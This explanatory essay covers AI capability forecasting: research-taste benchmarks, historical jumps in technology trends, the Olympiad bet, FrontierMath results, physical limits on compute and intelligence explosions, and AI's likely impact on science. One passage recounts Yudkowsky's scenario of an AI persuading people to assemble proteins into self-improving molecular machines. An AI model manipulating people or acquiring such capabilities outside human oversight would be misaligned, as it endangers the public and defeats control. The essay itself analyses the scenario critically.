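In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of research taste directly. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. The AI under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, but a separate AI wrote all the code, so programming skill didn't help. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end Nvidia chip. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt set the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of computation to reach a score and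 a model needed 20, the model's *compute multiplier* was 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

But the quality of the models' final results, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, even as the models got to a good answer much faster. A lab that needs better ideas may therefore gain less than expected from the 3-month figure.

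Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. Every task also came with a quick and reliable score. When they hid the scoring from two models on four of the tasks, the models' multipliers fell by about half, although the sample was too small to be sure of the effect.

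TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, but people in a real lab have to decide which problems are worth solving. Other tests suggest that AI is weaker at this:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time.
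- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared models' proposals with what researchers published the following year. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

Both tests reward agreement with people, so a model with better judgment than theirs could get a low score.

TasteVal's trend would substantially change the forecasts if it held for a whole lab. In the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August settings, the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate would rise from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. This assumes that the recent trend continues, that choosing problems improves as quickly as designing experiments, and that results from one chip carry over to a lab that runs many huge experiments at once.

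Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who had estimated that AI's help was too weak to make software progress self-sustaining. When they included better taste, progress became self-sustaining for most plausible settings, but only in a lab where AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to people, progress was self-sustaining only in the more favorable half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

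## Do the records show smooth progress or sudden jumps?

Forecasts of a fast or slow transition rely on a few years of data about AI. Records of other technologies go back much further, and if their progress rarely jumped, AI progress probably won't either, unless AI differs from them in some relevant way. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports the results of AI Impacts' search for jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books.

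### Ten large jumps in other technologies

The researchers offered rewards for examples of sudden progress, so their list is jumpier than a random sample of technologies would be. They measured jumps in years of earlier progress, extending each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve. Grace then judged which records lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events passed that test with jumps of more than a century:

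| Event | What jumped | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 to 62.5 meters |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About five times heavier than any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | Over a week to a few hours |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Time to send a short message | Far faster than the first cable |
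| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Far beyond earlier spans |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power compared with TNT | About 2 to 4,500 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | About 1 mile to 25 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time for a weapon to get from Moscow to New York | 14 hours to 24 minutes |
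| A new ceramic, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | About 30 to over 90 kelvin |

Another five events caused clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 caused jumps of at least ten years, but in trends that were too short or noisy for Grace to be confident.

The size of a jump depends on which curve you extend. Explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years. Nuclear weapons were a jump of three million years if that earlier progress followed a straight line, or about 5,600 years if it was exponential. The choice matters more for the ship *Great Eastern*, which was a jump of about 400 years on the usual curves, but only 11 to 13 years if ships were growing along a hyperbola, a curve that heads for infinity at a fixed date.

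Several of the ten were strange projects. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel apparently made the *Great Eastern* so big because he thought it would be good, but it lost money for years. The Paris Gun was accurate enough only to hit a city, and Germany wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Someone could perhaps have built such a gun earlier if they had seen a reason to. Across all of Grace's trends, jumps were more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship. Counting doubtful jumps, those 16 trends averaged 4.6 each and the other 22 averaged 0.7.

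Famous inventions often caused no jump. Penicillin, for example, caused none in US syphilis deaths. This fits Christiano's view that jumps happen mostly where few people are trying. Nuclear weapons fit it less well, because the United States spent about $23 billion on them (in 2018 dollars) and the result mattered a great deal. But they used a kind of energy that was new to explosives and that physicists had only recently discovered how to release.

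### From ten jumps to a base rate

The average trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, which gives a starting estimate of about 1% for the chance that AI will make such a jump in the next ten years. The starting estimate should be higher, at 14%, for the chance that AI will pass a particular level, such as AGI, in a jump. Such jumps supplied 14% of all the progress in the trends, because a single jump passes many levels at once.

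Both figures are probably too high for a typical technology because of how the researchers chose their trends. Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years. Even so, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. This happened with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists believed that theory ruled them out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found an unexpected ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. It hardly beat the earlier trend, but a related material passed 90 kelvin a year later, and the record reached about 125 by 1988. A new AI paradigm might also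 have an unimpressive first version, which would give about a year of warning before the jump.

### Why first appearances don't count

AI Impacts left out jumps from zero, such as the number of Xootr scooters going from zero to one on the first day of production. There had been no earlier progress, so the formula gives a jump of infinitely many years. Every new product would have such a jump, and the researchers were interested in jumps along existing trends.

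Critics think AGI could matter as soon as it first appears. The first airplane didn't fly far or fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and its builders didn't have to start with one the size of an albatross and gradually make it wider. If an incomplete AGI does nothing useful, the first complete one might likewise start at a high level. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a version of this idea in which general intelligence is a machine "that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". If that is right, a base rate that excludes first appearances leaves out the most relevant cases.

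The group replies that an important new technology should also cause a jump in some broader, older measure. For instance, an AGI that revolutionized the economy would suddenly improve people's ability to turn resources into profit, which they have been working on for a very long time. If no broader measure jumps, the technology's first appearance probably isn't very important. Weaker forms of AGI are also possible, since human minds are general without being vastly superhuman.

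This is a good reply, but it works only if you look at the right broad measure. For a long time cars were poor, got little attention and replaced few horses. Once they became good enough, they replaced most horses. The speed of travel may have improved fairly steadily throughout, but that wouldn't have helped horse breeders.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a prediction where their views differed. In late 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best high school students try to solve six difficult problems. They asked whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, at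 4%.

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes this as matching the world's best high schoolers. Each model solved the first five of the six problems but not the last. Yudkowsky therefore won the main bet with Christiano, although Christiano was right about the hardest problem.

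Suppose you thought before the contest that the two men were equally likely to have the better model of AI. A gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's numbers (16% against 8%), so your confidence in Yudkowsky should rise from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, and your confidence in Christiano would have risen only to 52%. Christiano therefore stood to lose much more credibility from the bet than Yudkowsky did. They stated limits rather than exact probabilities, so the evidence could be somewhat stronger than this.

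The result is better evidence about the speed of progress than about jumps. In 2024, specialized systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 points out of 42, earning a silver medal and falling one point short of gold. They needed up to three days for some problems, far more than the contest allows. So a slightly worse version came first, as Christiano would expect, but he underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Yudkowsky gave the result a 16% chance, so he doesn't seem to have expected it either.

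### Seven months ahead in hacking

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organizations because the model was so good at hacking. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then write an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of it. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

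The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. AISI calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

A lead of seven months is tiny by the standards of the historical study, where a jump counts as "substantial" only if it equals at least ten years of progress, about 17 times as much. That threshold may be too high for such a young field. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, and if progress has been steady since then, a ten-year jump would be larger than the whole distance from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra. A much smaller advance could still cause serious trouble. If the people who protect hospital computers had followed the trend,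 they would have prepared for this level of skill by November, but it came in April.

The podcaster Rob Wiblin was evenly split on whether people had exaggerated what Mythos could do. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he points out that the benchmarks aren't designed to measure what worried people most, the ability to find serious unknown flaws in important software. He also notes that practical impact can jump even when the trend is a straight line. He thinks the right response depends on how good the model is, whether or not people should have expected it to be that good.

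### FrontierMath, one score at a time

Mathematics is the best place to look for a jump, because AI's results there changed so much in 2026. In mid-2024, high school mathematics was still a challenge for AI systems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. By the end of 2025 they were solving extremely hard problems written for top experts. The table shows some of the record scores on Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark, which consists of the hardest of these problems. The last column gives the odds, which are the share of problems a model solved divided by the share it didn't.

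| Date | Model | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | 0.05 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 0.15 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 0.23 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 0.45 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 41 |

The score rose 26 percentage points in the first six months. A straight line at that rate reaches 66% by September 2026, which puts Astra about seven months ahead of the trend. Odds are better suited to extrapolation because, unlike percentages, they have no upper limit. They grew about 8.5-fold in the first six months, and growth at that rate would bring the score to 89% by September. On that scale, Astra was only about five months ahead.

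These estimates are rough. The score in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is for a revised version of Tier 4, and when a model gets nearly everything right, one more mistake changes the odds a lot. But the estimates do rule out a jump of ten years. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. The benchmark can therefore no longer measure how much better the next model is.

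Astra's advance looks smaller on broader measures. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's previous flagship. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. On Artificial Analysis' general index, it scored 61, the same as its predecessor (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

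### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

The record of solved problems, by contrast, shows a sudden jump. djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. Thirty-two were solved in the six months to December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

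We can measure this jump in years of earlier progress. If 32 is more than the total for those 34 years, the total was at most 31, or about 0.91 problems a year. Subtracting the half year that actually passed gives

32 ÷ (31 ÷ 34) − 0.5 ≈ 34.6 years

The jump is therefore at least 34.6 years, which AI Impacts would call substantial but not large. Even if mathematicians had solved as many problems every year as they did in their best earlier year, 32 solutions would have taken eight years, and the jump would be 7.5 years.

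However, the formula is meant for a single advance, and these solutions came from several systems over several months. It may be more accurate to say that the rate of solutions rose about 70-fold, from less than one problem a year to 64 a year. If that rate lasts, there will soon be no famous problems left to count, much as FrontierMath ran out of hard ones.

Only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems were counterexamples, single cases that show a conjecture is false, compared with a quarter of the results people found over the previous decade.

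### How steady growth can produce sudden results

AI was a few months ahead of its trend on the benchmark, while the count of solved problems jumped ahead by more than 34 years. Both can be right if ability grew fairly steadily and crossed a threshold. Suppose AI's mathematical ability starts at 100 on some scale and rises by 20 points a year, and 100 famous open problems have difficulties spread evenly from 200 to 230. AI solves none of them for the first five years, then all 100 in the next 18 months, even though its ability rises at the same rate throughout.

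The difficulties of real open problems probably bunch together like this. People have already solved most of the problems they could, so those still open are mostly just beyond the best mathematicians. An AI slightly worse than those mathematicians will solve hardly any of them, while a slightly better one may solve many, especially because a lab can run it on every problem at once. Leech and colleagues estimate that most results in OpenAI's October release took about three hours of ordinary computation each, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI could try all 4,000 problems for between $400,000 and $4 million.

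AI had smaller successes before the threshold. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that by July 2026 AI had made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own, and cites the unit distance problem. In early August, AI's greatest successes were still answers to questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). OpenAI released its hundreds of results two months later.

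Two of the ten historical jumps worked in a similar way. The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane flew at up to 30 miles an hour, about as fast as the record-holding ocean liner of 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend in crossing speed, which isn't a substantial jump. But it couldn't fly nearly far enough. Airplanes got faster for about 16 years before one could fly 1,600 miles without stopping, so all of those improvements in speed entered the record at once.

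Ballistic missiles had even less room for a gradual start. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Any missile that crossed would have beaten the speed record by hundreds of years' worth of progress. Grace thinks that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this jump.

### What thresholds mean for Yudkowsky and Christiano

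Yudkowsky has long argued that progress can be smooth on one measure and sudden on the one people care about. Mathematics in 2026 is one of the best examples. But this kind of jump doesn't require a new discovery or a sudden change in AI itself, so it is weak evidence for his more dramatic claim that AI's ability will leap from modest to overwhelming.

The Riemann hypothesis was a good test of Christiano's claim that a slightly worse version usually comes first. A function closely connected to the prime numbers has zeros in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis states that they all lie on the strip's center line. Before October 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of the strip. OpenAI's model then ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such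 a strong partial result without also proving the full hypothesis.

Both men were right about this case. Even a problem that looked all-or-nothing yielded a partial result first, and four other papers in the same release already used it. But the full proof came only about six weeks later, the kind of short gap that Yudkowsky expects.

Neither of them was mainly making a prediction about mathematics. Christiano was mainly predicting how quickly the world economy will speed up, and the economy may not have a threshold like this. In the example above, suppose the 100 problems are jobs, with difficulties spread evenly from 100 to 300, and ability still rises by 20 points a year. Each job still has its own threshold, but AI crosses them one at a time, learning to do ten jobs a year for ten years.

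A sudden change is more likely where many tasks are about equally difficult, or where a lot depends on one ability. AI research could be such a case if progress speeds up greatly once AI can do the work without people. It is hard to know in advance where the threshold is. In January 2026, scores on Tier 4 were visibly rising fast, but no scale showed how far above Tier 4 the famous open problems were. Missile engineers could calculate the speed they needed, whereas even Terence Tao was still guessing 2050 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis five weeks before it was proved.

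## How far above human ability is the ceiling?

The laws of physics limit what any computer can do, so AI progress has to stop somewhere. In March 2025, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published Davidson's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* The paper estimates the distance to that point in effective compute, setting aside human constraints such as regulation. Forethought calls it a "rough research note" and warns that it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions.

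| Source of progress | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 12, possibly more |
| Better chips | About 6 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | About 14 |

### The room for better software

The software estimate starts with how much computation a person needs to learn. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and learns for 30 years, which is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, the total is

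10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10<sup>29</sup> operations, which would put it as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-2. If each of those operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. Software could therefore become 100,000 times more efficient just by matching the brain.

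The brain is not the limit either. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess how much several kinds of improvement could add:

| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| No time spent on irrelevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
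| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| The best of human variation, combined | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

The largest item comes from a rule for language models: they use computation most efficiently when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, but if it takes in one piece of data a second, it gets only 10<sup>9</sup> in 30 years. If the rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained on far more data could match a brain's performance with 4 or 5 orders of magnitude less computation. But the brain's design is very different from a language model's, so the rule may not apply.

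Some of the other gains come from avoiding evolution's constraints. A synapse can respond only to what happens near it, whereas AI training can adjust a whole network at once. Evolution also gets stuck with bad designs, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began.

Multiplying the low guesses gives a gain of about 7,300, or almost four orders of magnitude. The high guesses give 14 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and Houlden cut to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. Adding the five orders of magnitude between GPT-6 and the brain gives a range of 9 to 15, and Forethought's 12 is the midpoint. Davidson and Houlden made the 10,000-fold cut on judgment alone, so the top of the range is little more than a guess.

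### Chips and energy

Forethought measures chip technology by how many operations a chip does with one joule of energy. The best chips managed about 10<sup>13</sup> in 2025, and current kinds of chip might improve another 200-fold. The limit beyond that comes from *Landauer's principle*, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. One joule can pay for at most 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, and Forethought allows 10 to cover the steps in between:

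3 × 10<sup>20</sup> ÷ 10 = 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule

That is three million times the efficiency of 2025 chips, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 6. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations from each joule, only five times as many as those chips. *Reversible computing*, which avoids erasing information, could in theory go beyond Landauer's limit.

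Energy also limits how many chips people can run. Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that might grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000, but this would take roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet, leaving little for farms and forests. Together, these two increases could give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing everything the Sun emits would add another nine orders of magnitude.

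### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI improves AI so effectively that progress becomes very fast. Forethought distinguishes three kinds by what the AI has to improve, and adds up the room for each:

| Kind | What AI improves | Total orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Software only | 12 |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | 12 + 6 = 18 |
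| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | 12 + 6 + 5 = 23 on Earth, or 12 + 6 + 14 = 32 with all solar energy |

Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each order of magnitude equals a year of progress at that rate. A software explosion that reached the limit would bring twelve years of such progress. The totals don't measure how long the progress would take, and surrounding the Sun with solar panels would presumably take longer than writing better software.

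### The estimate with a smaller training run

The figure of 10<sup>29</sup> operations for GPT-6 was a projection, and the training runs that companies have described since are much smaller. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>. With 10<sup>26</sup> in place of 10<sup>29</sup>, the gap between AI and human learning shrinks from five orders of magnitude to two:

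lowest estimate: 2 + 4 = 6

highest estimate: 2 + 10 = 12

The range is now 6 to 12 instead of 9 to 15, and its midpoint falls from 12 to 9. This is only an illustration, because "most" leaves out some models and nobody knows whether Claude's operations are as useful as a brain's. Someone replying to backslashN guesses that one of the largest Claude models took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would raise both ends of the range by half an order of magnitude. Many others took considerably less than 10<sup>26</sup>, and at 10<sup>25</sup> the range would be 5 to 11.

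Labs may already have used some of the room for better software. If better algorithms let them do with 10<sup>26</sup> operations what Forethought expected to take 10<sup>29</sup>, they have used three of the twelve orders of magnitude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Over the 21 months since March 2025, that comes to a factor of 23, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is less than half of the three. Forethought may also have overestimated how fast training runs would grow, or had a more capable GPT-6 in mind.

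The smaller number is how much software improvements could add to a training run of a particular size, so it doesn't lower the ceiling itself. If a lab later went from 10<sup>26</sup> operations to 10<sup>29</sup>, it would get the other three orders of magnitude from chips, and with the best possible software it would reach the same ceiling.

### From effective compute to ability

More effective compute would make AIs more numerous, faster and more capable, but a trillion times more wouldn't make them a trillion times smarter. Davidson and Houlden use a rough conversion by Ryan Greenblatt for a millionfold increase. A lab might start with 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people. After the increase, it could have 30 million that think 120 times as fast as people. Each AI's lead over the top human expert would be about three times as big as that expert's lead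 over a median one.

The conversion assumes that effective compute will keep adding ability as it has in recent years, but the link between training and ability already looks uneven. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but that measured ability did not speed up nearly as much.

It is also hard to predict which abilities a lower loss will bring. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.7, but this record gives little reason to trust predictions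 of what they will be.

One reply is that loss covers only pre-training, while effective compute is supposed to include every kind of improvement. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among open-weight reasoning models with equal loss, scores on a capability index still rose about half as fast as the best models' scores.

AI ability shows no sign yet of leveling off. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. This is a good reason to expect the next order of magnitude to be useful, but a much weaker reason to expect the twelfth to be.

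### Slowing down long before the limit

AI could also slow down while the ceiling is still far above it. Software progress accelerates only while the returns to research, *r*, are above 1. In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit. Their median starting value is 1.2, so the share of the way that AI covers before *r* drops below 1 is

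(1.2 − 1) ÷ 1.2 = 1/6

Their median distance to the limit is 11 orders of magnitude, so the acceleration would end after about two orders of magnitude. Software would keep improving through the other nine, but more and more slowly unless the lab also got more chips. This is why they give only about a 20% chance that software alone will compress more than ten years of AI progress into one, even though they think the ceiling is very high. They give about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years into one.

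They may still be too optimistic. Erdil and Barnett, whom they cite as skeptics, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. AI systems just before full automation will probably have already found the easiest improvements. The software gains in the estimate are also far larger than any on record. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, but found no examples of much larger gains.

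The comparison with GPT-2 is a bit unfair, though. It shows how few resources a lab now needs to reproduce an old ability, while the estimate concerns how much more ability a lab could get from the same computation. Reducing the resources needed for an old ability probably has a much closer limit. For example, no software will ever train an AGI with the computation that GPT-4 uses to produce one token. Some technologies have also improved by more than two orders of magnitude without reaching a limit. The cost of a transistor, for example, fell about 100-million-fold between 1969 and 2005.

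### Does progress stall near human knowledge?

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, written by a neuroscientist, argues for a much lower ceiling and predicts that progress will flatten once AI reaches roughly our level of knowledge. Its most interesting argument is about data. If AI companies already train on 10% of all books and the internet, using the rest would give them ten times as much data. But if each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, they could gain that amount only once more.

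After that, AI would have to produce new knowledge itself. The neuroscientist thinks this will be slow because somebody has to test ideas in the real world, and a simulation contains only what people already know. On this view, the upper limit is something like a very intelligent person who has memorized everything humanity knows.

Better algorithms could get around some of this, since people learn from far less text than language models do. The neuroscientist suggests that evolution may have trained our brains in advance, as pre-training does for a model, but the genome is too small to hold much detailed knowledge. The essay also compares AI with sorting algorithms, which improved most between 1956 and 1959 and only slightly since. But the sorting methods of 1959 were already close to a provable minimum, and nobody has proved the same of today's training methods. In the comments, the neuroscientist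 called the point about algorithms the weakest and agreed that huge efficiency gains must exist somewhere, since a brain runs on about 12 watts.

The ceiling is also unlikely to be at human ability. Humans are the first species on Earth to do science, and the first is unlikely to be the best possible. Biology limits the human brain, since neurons fire at most a hundred or so times a second and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. A reader of the essay agreed that progress will follow an S-shaped curve, but expected the curve to flatten far above human level.

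The mathematics of 2026 also went beyond what people knew. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude was not in any book and needed no new data from the physical world. Rubinstein ran two computer checks on it and found no error. The neuroscientist could still be right that AI will run short of facts where progress depends on slow experiments. But that would limit how quickly AI learns about the world more than how well it reasons about what it has learned.

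Even an AI at the neuroscientist's ceiling would know everything that humanity knows, which no person ever has. A lab could also run many copies of it, each much faster than a person.

### AGI can be near while the ceiling is far

Suppose AGI needs ten times as much effective compute as today's systems have, and the ceiling is another 18 orders of magnitude above that. Reaching AGI would then cover one of the 19 orders of magnitude between today's systems and the ceiling, or about 5% of the way. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AGI is a year away and the ceiling is 18 years beyond it. A forecaster can therefore believe both that AGI is close and that most AI progress is still to come.

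Davidson and Houlden held a view like this in 2025. They imagined that AI able to do all AI research would take 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, a tenth of what they thought the biggest lab could manage by the end of the decade. They also expected that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after that.

The opposite combination of views is just as consistent. Someone could agree with Byrnes that language models will never become AGI, expect the missing idea to take 25 years, and agree with the neuroscientist that AI will then stop improving not far above the level of the best people. That person would expect AGI much later than Davidson and Houlden do, and would place the ceiling much closer to AGI than they do.

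## What could advanced systems achieve in science and engineering?

A high ceiling matters to science only if more intelligence would speed science up, and people disagree about how much it would. Yudkowsky expects an AI far above human level to quickly reach technologies that people might need centuries to develop. Amodei expects AI only somewhat better than the best people to achieve up to a century of progress in biology in about a decade, so he could be right even if the ceiling is fairly low. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow gains however high the ceiling is, because they think the main limits lie outside AI.

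### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei guesses that a "country of geniuses" would make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in its first five to ten years. It would consist of millions of AIs, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and able to run experiments by controlling robots or directing people. The five to ten years begin only when such AI exists. Amodei was still using the same definition of it in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

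He reasons that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools, such as CRISPR or cheap genome sequencing. The same people often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. They also tend to come later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes.

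Smarter biologists would probably have saved some of those 25 years, but they would still have had to wait for data. Biologists worked out what CRISPR does for bacteria partly by comparing its sequences with those of viruses, which they could do only after someone had sequenced the viruses.

Amodei names five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
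- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days.
- People, including their laws, habits and governments.
- The laws of physics.

Some of these limits loosen over time. For example, AI might design a bigger particle accelerator, or a test on cells that replaces an experiment on animals.

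His specific forecasts are bold even for a compressed century. He thinks that cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95% or more. Death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and at that pace a 95% fall takes

log 0.05 ÷ log 0.98 ≈ 148 years

He also thinks the human lifespan could double to about 150 years, because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. He grants that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, which is a different problem from slowing aging. Nobody could confirm a doubling within ten years, because the people who benefited would have to live long enough to show it.

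### Yudkowsky's shortcut

Yudkowsky expects much more from thought alone. In 2008 he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. In 2022 he described an AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins to form tiny machines that can build better ones. The result would be *molecular manufacturing*, in which machines the size of molecules assemble structures with great precision.

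An AI that could do this would skip most of the experiments normally needed to turn an idea into a working technology. Yudkowsky points out that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that they have been quieter since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it.

AlphaFold supports Yudkowsky only up to a point. It did better than decades of physics modeling, as Amodei also notes. But it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that biologists had already determined by experiment, and nobody has a similar archive of working molecular factories. The apple example also has too little data. Three frames of video fit Newton's theory about as well as Einstein's, and no amount of intelligence is enough to choose between theories that predict the same pictures. Yudkowsky himself said that relativity would be one hypothesis among others at that stage,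 perhaps not the leading one.

His position is stronger where people already know the relevant laws. The physics of molecules is well understood, so an AI could in principle simulate a molecular machine before anyone builds it. Exact simulations quickly become impossible as the number of electrons grows, so chemists use approximations and check them by experiment. A far more intelligent AI might find much better approximations. It could also stick to designs whose behavior is easy to predict, as engineers do when they give a bridge a wide safety margin. Nobody knows how many experiments it would still need, and "very few" is a strong assumption about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

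### Narayanan and Kapoor's slow spread

In their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes it, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people choose to use the products, and organizations then change their procedures, rules and habits, with each step depending on the one before.

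Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electric power in factories. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

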